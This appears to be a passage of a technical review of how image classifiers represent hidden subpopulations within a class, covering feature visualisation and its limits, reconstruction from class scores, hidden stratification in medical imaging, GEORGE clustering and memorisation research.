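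For the class "hummingbird", the picture for the second component showed a bird feeder but no bird. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Photographs taken at feeders are therefore a subpopulation of the class, and the network has a direction for their background.

To check this on real photographs, the researchers sorted the 9 million pictures of the OpenImages collection by the component's value. From the top 625 that the robust network labelled "hummingbird", they kept the 77 that contained no hummingbird and that three ordinary classifiers also labelled "hummingbird". Many of these showed red flowers, since OpenImages has few feeders, so the researchers added feeder photographs from Flickr. For "freight car", where the component was graffiti, they found 179 such pictures. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, which have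 their own ImageNet class, but all four networks still labelled them "hummingbird". So a feeder is enough for the label, and the class score contains something like "a hummingbird or a feeder". This is good evidence of an "or" in a classifier trained on clean labels, although this "or" joins an object to a background, not two kinds of object.

In about 13 hours, a person looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 classes and marked those that showed something other than the class object. After a second person reviewed the list, 322 components in 230 classes remained. The count leaves out components that show a particular kind of the class object, so it doesn't measure how many subpopulations have their own features.

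Neuhaus and colleagues also modified the robust network by setting every positive contribution from a marked component to zero. To measure the effect, they collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, each showing the feature without the class object. They then estimated the chance that a test photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than one of these photographs. The change raised this chance from 63.0% to 76.3% and lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%, so the network's decisions depend on these components. For ordinary classifiers trained on the same 1,000 classes, the chance was about 80% to 88% without any modification, so they also rely on the features, though apparently less. But this comparison is biased against the robust network, because the researchers used its component values to choose the photographs.

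Principal components can miss the subpopulations of a class like the airplane-and-dog class. In the toy either-or network, an airplane contributes $(1,0)$ to the class score and a dog contributes $(0,1)$, so the only direction of variation is $(1,-1)$. Its entries add up to zero, so $\alpha$ is zero for every picture and ascent cannot increase it, even though the network has a dedicated neuron for each kind of picture. If airplanes contributed $(2,0)$ instead, the component would favour airplanes, and the synthesised picture would show an airplane and never a dog. The method finds whatever raises the score above the class average, so it is better at finding an extra cue, such as a feeder, than at finding two equal halves of a class.

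Principal components can reveal features that single neurons miss. An earlier study examined the five most influential neurons for each class in another robust ResNet-50. For the same hummingbird class, all five responded to similar photographs and none revealed the feeder, but the principal components of that network did. A last layer with 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes probably spreads many features over several neurons. However, principal components are orthogonal by construction, so some of their diversity comes from the method.

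### Reconstructing a photograph from its class scores

Ascent gives a picture that raises a class's score, but a network could also register differences within a class that have little effect on that score. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a photograph another network can redraw from the classifier's scores alone. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator draws pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from photographs. The generator received a photograph's 1,000 ImageNet scores and random noise, and the discriminator judged whether a picture looked real and whether it fitted the scores. They trained separate generators for a robust ResNet-152, an ordinary ResNet-152 and an ordinary Inception-V3.

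On new photographs, the reconstructions generally kept the type of object, colours, textures and background, but lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. Four people compared reconstructions from the two ResNets with the originals and chose the robust network's as closer in 76.5% of comparisons. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer on an automatic measure of perceptual distance, at 0.314 compared with 0.376 for the ordinary network.

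Under complete neural collapse, all photographs of a class would have the same scores, so the generator could draw only a typical member of the class. The detail in the reconstructions shows that information about differences within a class can reach a classifier's output. The reconstructions give only a lower bound on that information, since a generator may fail to use small differences. For the same reason, the ordinary network may hold as much detail as the robust one, but in a form that is harder for the generator to use.

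The generator also adds detail of its own, because it learned from ImageNet photographs and can generate plausible fur or grass whatever the scores contain. Teterwak and colleagues separated the two sources by keeping the scores fixed and sampling new noise. Whatever changed from one sample to the next was missing from the scores. The changes were mostly in pose, size and position, and were larger for the ordinary network. Details that stay fixed and match the original are better evidence about the classifier, unless they are typical of the class.

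Even good reconstructions left out something the classifiers use. When the researchers fed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back into the networks, the robust network gave the right label only 54% of the time and the ordinary network 49.3%.

In a 1,000-class classifier, most of the detail about a dog probably sits in the 999 scores other than its own class score, such as those for other breeds. A classifier trained on Yang and colleagues' five merged CIFAR-10 pairs has only five scores. The other four scores are even less useful for telling airplanes from dogs, which share a label, because ships (which resemble airplanes) and cats (which resemble dogs) share another. Even if reconstructions from such a network were poor, airplanes and dogs might still be far apart in its earlier layers.

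### Newer image priors

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, used a much stronger prior: Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. They ran it in a mode where the starting noise and the encoded prompt completely determine the image, then changed both by gradient ascent to raise a neuron's output or a class probability. The results look like photographs even when the classifier is not robust, so the method can examine ordinary networks directly.

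Stable Diffusion can draw airplanes and dogs without a classifier, so generated images of both would be weak evidence that the classifier learned a separate feature for each. The starting prompts also bring in information from outside the classifier. A vision-language model lists the objects in the photographs that most activate a neuron, and the optimization starts from the object whose generated pictures activate the neuron most.

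Measurements on the finished pictures can still be good evidence. The researchers examined four last-layer neurons in an ordinary ImageNet classifier that all respond to some kind of water. On the pictures made for each neuron, that neuron averaged between 12.7 and 18.2, while none of the other three averaged above 2.7. The prior might explain why the pictures show water, but not why a neuron responds so weakly to pictures made to activate one of the others. The four neurons may still respond to the same ordinary photographs of water, which are far less extreme than these pictures.

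Augustin and colleagues also retested some of Neuhaus and colleagues' background components. They started from photographs of other classes and increased a component while trying to preserve the rest of the image. Increasing a great white shark component in a photograph of an alligator changed the surface of the water and raised the shark probability from 0.09 to 0.41, without adding any part of a shark. Increasing the water-jet component of "fireboat" in a photograph of a grey whale raised the fireboat probability from 0.00 to 0.97. These results are more convincing than they would be if the starting images had favoured the target class.

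Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to generative priors because no one can tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the generator. They use no generator, and they don't maximise a class score either. For a class, they take 50 reference photographs and record how the activations in each channel of several layers are distributed. They then adjust a synthetic picture $x$ until its activations have a similar distribution, by minimising

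$$\sum_{\ell,c}\Big\lVert\,\text{sort}\,A_{\ell c}(x)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\text{sort}\,A_{\ell c}(x_i)\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $A_{\ell c}(x)$ is the list of activations of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$, $x_i$ is a reference photograph and $N$ is the number of references. Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the picture has to contain the right amount of each feature, but the features can be anywhere in it.

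To look for variety within a class, one study split the training photographs of each of three ImageNet classes into ten clusters and synthesized a picture from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. The pictures spread out across the class, but this was nearly guaranteed because each was made to match a different set of photographs. The result shows at most that the network's layers distinguish the clusters, not that the class score depends on the differences between them.

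Another of their experiments shows how much the references matter. They contaminated the reference set with photographs from outside the class and checked whether the classifier, and a separate CLIP model, still recognised the intended class:

| Outside photographs | Classifier recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
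| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

CLIP recognised the class less and less often, while the classifier's accuracy barely changed. The classifier's confidence in a synthesised picture therefore can't be used to check where the content came from. Görgün and colleagues also have a version that weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron, which brings it closer to testing what the neuron depends on. For the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted picture kept little more than the cap and the colour of the spores.

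Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went to the other extreme, with a prior that has no training data behind it. They write a picture as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions $r$, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}(P_r)\Big).$$

Ascent changes the components at all resolutions at once. Changing a coarse component changes many pixels together, which favours broad shapes over grain. With random shifts and added noise, this kind of ascent on ordinary CLIP models produced coherent pictures that matched a text description, while ascent on the pixels produced the usual noise. A version with the shifts, the noise and several models, but without the multiple resolutions, produced some structure but no coherent picture.

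This prior contains general facts about pictures but nothing about dogs, so anything specific to dogs must come from the network or the text. It also adds little variety. Four independent runs on the prompt "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gave four similar scenes that differed in their details, much as the work of Erhan and colleagues would suggest. Quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no obvious reason.

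CLIP learned from captions that name many kinds of object, so these pictures don't show what a network learns from merged labels. But the same prior could be used with both an ordinary and a robust classifier trained on the same merged classes. If both gave recognisable pictures, a difference in variety between the two sets would be hard to attribute to the prior.

### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthesised pictures are unrelated to their normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from pictures still being synthesised, with 99.49% accuracy. On photographs, the circuit passes on a unit's normal output, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. During synthesis, it passes on the output of a different unit, so they could make the pictures show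 anything, including the Mona Lisa. In a ResNet-50, they used extra filters that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the very strong activations that synthesis produces. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and accuracy didn't change.

Such circuits do not arise by accident in training, so the researchers also examined unmodified networks. They compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs of a class and images synthesised for that class. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where synthesised crocodiles were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of crocodiles. It rose in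 the last third.

They also found that 2% to 4% of the units in ordinary ResNets never respond to any ImageNet training photograph. Pictures synthesised for these units look like those for any other unit, so a picture doesn't prove that the network uses the feature it shows. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a related problem in an image generator, where the pictures synthesised for one channel mixed fur, eyes, noses and paws, while the real images that activated it showed dogs, cats and bears. The synthesised activation peaked at 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5.

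The paper by Geirhos and colleagues also contains an impossibility proof. Suppose someone receives the inputs at which a function $f$ is lowest and highest, together with its values there, and uses any rule $D$ to predict $f$ everywhere else. For neural networks in general, and for several narrower families, there is always another function $f'$ in the family with the same lowest and highest points for which

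$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(x)\big|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}\big).$$

Guessing the midpoint everywhere does just as well, so in the worst case the pictures add nothing.

Synthesis can give the same picture even for two weighted sums with very different weights. Let $x_1$ be the amount of dog pattern in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of airplane pattern, both between 0 and 1. The scores $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, so synthesis would give a dog together with an airplane for both. But a dog alone scores 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second.

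The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible inputs, so it doesn't establish how well synthesis works on typical trained networks and natural photographs. It also assumes that the observer gets only two pictures. Methods with many starting points or targets produce more, but an unrestricted function could still behave differently on inputs outside any finite set of pictures. A synthesised dog that gets a high score still shows that at least one dog-like picture is enough for a high score, but it doesn't show whether photographs of dogs get their scores for the same reason.

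Geirhos and colleagues don't think the method should be abandoned, and others have looked for ways around the problem. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a natural photograph and strengthens whatever in it activates the neuron. The resulting pictures activate neurons through the same circuits as photographs do, unlike those from conventional synthesis. This supports the criticism of conventional synthesis and offers a remedy, but most of the content in these pictures comes from the original photograph. *CoSy* (2024) compared a class's output for photographs and for generated pictures of the same class, across 50 classes, and found that the two largely overlapped. This supports using realistic generated pictures as test inputs, but it is weaker support for ascent, which searches for extreme activations. Agreement at the output also doesn't show agreement in earlier layers.

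### Checks on synthesised variety

For a merged class, leaving one kind of example out of training is the most direct way to check whether the starts or the prior supply it. A researcher could train a second network in the same way but without any airplanes, then run the same synthesis from the same starts. If airplanes still appeared, they must have come from the starts or the prior.

*Don't trust your eyes* compares how a network processes synthesised and natural images, layer by layer. The same method could also separate subpopulations. At each layer, a synthesised dog should produce activations more like those of dog photographs than those of airplane photographs, even when dogs and airplanes share a label. If this similarity appeared only in the final layers, the synthesised image would be poor evidence about features earlier in the network. Robust classifiers need testing too, since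 Geirhos and colleagues ran their comparison on an ordinary one.

If synthesis points to a particular neuron or direction, researchers can use real photographs to check whether it responds to only one subpopulation at activations within its normal range. They could also sort a large unlabelled collection of images by how strongly each activates the feature, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, to see whether it responds to dogs or to something that often appears with them, such as grass. Setting the feature to zero would then test whether the merged class's score depends on it.

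## Unlabelled subpopulations found in practical classifiers

Unlike the researchers who merged labels in the experiments, people who build classifiers for practical use rarely know which kinds of picture share a label. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers central and peripheral tumours. A classifier can do well on a label as a whole but badly on an unlabelled part of it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. The overall score hides the problem because the common subpopulations dominate the average. In one of the paper's examples, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. After a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, the researchers found that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

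### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is one of 14 conditions labelled in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a published classifier and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. (The AUC is the chance that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

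A chest drain predicts the collapsed-lung label well, but a classifier that detects drains is little use for diagnosis, because doctors insert the drain after they have found the collapsed lung. Untreated cases are the dangerous ones, and they have no drain. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 came mostly from patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

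Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether clustering could find the split without a radiologist. They ran k-means on the network's representations of the pneumothorax images and compared a cluster where the classifier made few errors with one where it made many. Drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. Since 80% of all these images show a drain, the proportion in the low-error cluster is close to that of a random sample, while the proportion in the high-error cluster is far lower. The representation therefore separated the two kinds of image to a fair degree, although the images with drains did not form a pure cluster.

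The same method found almost nothing in a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.98 for images with metal hardware to 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but both conditions were about as common in the high-error cluster as in the low-error one (29% and 26% for hardware, 12% and 8% for joint disease).

The gap of 0.17 suggests that the pneumothorax score depends partly on the drain, as the "hummingbird" score did on the feeder. The gap isn't proof, because nobody erased the drains from the images or set a drain feature to zero. Images with drains were also more common and had more reliable labels, which could explain some of the gap.

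### Clustering a class and retraining for its worst cluster

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020, revised in 2022), turned this kind of clustering into a method called GEORGE, which looks for the subpopulations and then tries to repair the classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the class labels.
2. Take its last-layer representations, compress them to a few dimensions and cluster each class separately. The number of clusters comes from an automatic score of how well separated they are.
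3. Train a new classifier that minimises the average loss of whichever cluster is currently doing worst.

With $\tilde z_i$ for the cluster of training example $i$ and $n_c$ for the size of cluster $c$, the third step solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_c\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,\tilde z_i=c}L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a cluster that makes up 1% of the data contributes little to it. Here, training focuses entirely on that cluster as long as its loss is the highest.

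GEORGE was tested on four datasets. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and 95% of the 8s have been removed. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a face has blond hair, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant. The table gives the results from the 2022 revision, which differ slightly from those first published.

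| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Retraining with the true subpopulation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst subpopulation | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST, worst subpopulation | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, worst subpopulation | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, lesions without a coloured patch (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

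Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2 points on the first three datasets. Retraining with random groups gave about the same results as ordinary training, so the gains came from the clusters.

However, the clusters were far from pure. In CelebA, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men. These figures imply that it held more than a third of all the blond faces. It may have collected the blond faces that were hard for the classifier, including those of men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a large network pre-trained on other pictures, 93% of the matching cluster were blond men, and the worst-case accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%. The clustering algorithm could therefore separate blond men more clearly in the pre-trained network's representation than in the classifier's. On the other three datasets,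 the classifier's representation worked better.

The skin lesion images gave the cleanest clusters. An unlabelled coloured patch appears in 48% of the benign photographs. Together, the clusters without patches contained over 97% of the patchless benign images and almost nothing else. The patch makes a benign lesion easy to recognise without looking at the lesion, so representing it helps the network classify these images. In 70% of the training runs, the patchless images split again, and in one of the resulting clusters at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others.

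The AUC of 0.957 over all the images doesn't show how much harder the biopsied lesions are to classify. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a clinic that set its alarm threshold from the pooled results would miss more cancers among those lesions than it intended. Retraining didn't help, even with the true subpopulation labels. Sohoni and colleagues say retraining can fix poor performance on a subpopulation that is rare, but not on one that resembles the other class. The biopsied lesions seem to be the second kind.

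### Which subpopulations clustering can find

Sohoni and colleagues argue that clustering should work because a classifier's prediction depends only on the last-layer representation. If two subpopulations had the same distribution there, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy guarantees some separation. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of airplanes right and 60% of the dogs that share their label. Given equal numbers of each, an observer who guesses "airplane" whenever the classifier is right and "dog" whenever it is wrong will be correct on 67.5% of the pictures. If the classifier gets 95% of both right, this rule is no better than chance, and the argument does not guarantee any separation. Airplanes and dogs may still lie far apart, as they did in the merged CIFAR-10 pairs, or they may have collapsed together, in which case clustering may fail.

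Clustering is most likely to find subpopulations that the classifier already treats differently. This helps with finding errors, but it gives a biased sample for estimating how often classifiers form separate features, because clustering tends to miss subpopulations that the classifier handles equally well, whether with one shared detector or two good separate ones.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, go further and doubt that clustering a network's representations finds even the subpopulations behind its errors. Training makes a network ignore variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences between scanners, so they think its representation often suppresses the irregularities that cause it to fail. They instead clustered the X-rays by how much of each image is fine detail and how much is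 broad shading, without using the network. The classifier's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label proportions, in some cases nearly twice as much.

This and the argument from accuracy gaps can both be right, although they appear to conflict. The guaranteed separation is only as large as the gap in accuracy, so it may be small enough that clustering misses it even though a probe can find it. Sohoni and colleagues allow for this by also clustering on the part of the representation perpendicular to the decision boundary. Halimi and colleagues show that image detail predicts failure, which is not enough to show that the representation has lost that detail.

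A search in practical data can find a division that nobody had in mind, which an experiment with merged labels can't. The biopsied lesions are one example. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (2020), a post by Sohoni and colleagues about GEORGE, describes another, in which handwritten 7s with a line through the middle often formed their own cluster, although the researchers had not known to look for them. Such divisions also occur at their natural frequencies. In medicine, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the important failures don't always match the patient information that developers have recorded.

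Yang and colleagues could score their recovered clusters against ten true classes, but Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* that nobody has the true subpopulation labels for real data. A search that finds nothing may have missed a subpopulation, or there may have been none. They grouped X-rays and skin lesion images using CLIP representations together with the classifier's own predictions. The classifier's accuracy varied more across these groups than across groups based on age, sex and other records.

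Including the predictions makes large gaps easier to produce, though. One group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them. At most 17 of its roughly 700 errors can be missed cancers, so the group consists mostly of benign lesions that the classifier called malignant. Lesions within a group also tended to share visible features such as colour, so this group may well be a real kind of lesion, but the low accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

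*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports Johnson and colleagues' finding that when people collect all the examples of the concept a discovered group seems to represent, the model often does no worse on them. The search had selected the examples of the concept that the model got wrong and left out those it got right.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested how much such searches miss by building 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one known subpopulation, chosen because the model did worse on it. The model did worse because the subpopulation was rare, broke a correlation that held elsewhere, or had many wrong labels. Earlier methods found the known subpopulation in at most 23% of the cases. Their new method, which also uses representations from outside the classifier, found it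 in 36%.

### Rare subpopulations and memorised examples

Small subpopulations are the hardest to find. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods missed small, well-separated clusters, so they had to generate too many clusters and then discard the spurious ones. A subpopulation with a single training picture can't form a cluster. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such subpopulations together matter a great deal.

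In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations with a long tail, meaning that a few are common and very many are rare. With $n$ training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of the data will typically supply one example or none. Learning the label of that one example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation, a gain of about $1/n$. If the example is instead a freak that will never recur, learning its label gains nothing. From one example, a learner can't tell which it is, so to avoid losing the useful ones it has to learn them all. The price of not doing so is

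$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E[\text{number of single examples not fitted}],$$

where $\tau_1$ is in effect the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and for 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

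Feldman's measure of memorisation is the self-influence by which Sanyal and colleagues picked out isolated pictures:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid\text{trained without } i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained classifier, and a label counts as memorised if the value is large.

A classifier can also memorise a subpopulation's examples instead of learning an averaged or dedicated feature for it. In the cluster model from the proofs, a picture is a centre plus noise of about the same length, $\sqrt d$. If a rare cluster has only one training picture, nothing in the data distinguishes its centre from its noise, so suppose that a neuron's weights copy the picture. The neuron then responds to that picture with about $2d$ and to a new picture from the same cluster with about $d$. If the weights are instead the average of $m$ pictures from the cluster, the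 responses are $d(1+1/m)$ and $d$. With ten pictures, the response to training examples is only 10% larger, and the neuron is nearly a dedicated feature. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes the same progression in general terms, in which more data lets a learner average out the noise in individual examples and memorise less of each one.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For each picture, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6.

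They also looked for memorised training pictures that raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test picture by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test pictures, only one training picture had such an effect, and the two pictures usually look alike. This is good evidence that ordinary classifiers rely on single training examples for some rare subpopulations, although the share of the test set is small.

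In another experiment, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang took the last-layer representation from a network trained on all the data and retrained only the final classification step, with and without each picture. This procedure completely failed to detect the memorised examples. Presumably the earlier layers had already placed each odd picture with its class, so leaving it out of the last step changed little. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the deep representation. Their experiments don't show whether the network memorises a picture with a dedicated neuron or with many small adjustments.

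*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score actually measures whether a network can generalise to a picture from the rest of the training set. In its experiments, the score was unrelated to how well a network could learn random labels, a more direct sign of memorising. This criticism matters little for subpopulations, because a rare subpopulation would supply exactly the kind of picture that the rest of the class doesn't help to classify. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds support for the theory in image and language experiments but says it is unclear how far some of the theoretical settings extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorisation can also help a network handle new combinations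 of rare features.

### Reading groups from inside the network

Clustering takes place after training, and the classifier doesn't output which group an input belongs to. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) built a network that does. It starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" branch for the training pictures the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. The network then trains to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. On a new picture, the branch with the highest output gives both the class and the group.

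This should isolate a minority if the network first learns a shortcut. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and that the first round of training goes by the background 98% of the time. The mismatched birds then make up

$$\frac{0.98\times0.05}{0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.05}\approx72\%$$

of the errors, although they are 5% of the data. In the experiments, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond branch received 73% of the blond men. Only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch went to the hard benign branch, whereas 99.7% of those with a patch went to the easy one.

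Worst-case accuracy rose to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, far above GEORGE's 76.2% and 53.7%. On U-MNIST it was 93.7%, no better than ordinary training.

The branches can still be impure. If the landbird figures held for the training set, which has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, the hard branch would contain about 150 of the landbirds on water and up to 270 of those on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this problem with unbalanced data and also say that the method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn, which is the same selection effect built into the network. Because training deliberately separates the branches, the results show that a network can keep such groups apart when its outputs require it, but an ordinary classifier with one output per class might not.

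Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features inside a classifier without changing it. The classifier sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as the Boeing 737, with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's activations at 49 positions in each picture, then inspected the patches that activated each feature most. Some features matched parts of aircraft, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. For three of the eight features Sharma studied in detail, all of the top 50 patches came from one family. One of these responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the 737. None was entirely clean, and the landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

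Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the picture never changed the prediction and barely lowered the score. The classifier apparently spreads its evidence over many features, so when one is removed, the others are enough to preserve the prediction. Sharma chose the eight features by hand because they were easy to interpret, so they may not be typical of the 8,192.

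These features respond to parts of an aircraft and sometimes to one labelled family, but this doesn't show that any of them responds to one subpopulation within a family. The dataset could be used to test this because it also labels each aircraft's variant within its family. Someone could check whether any feature responds to some variants of the 737 and not others, then suppress all the features for one variant together to see whether only that variant's score falls.
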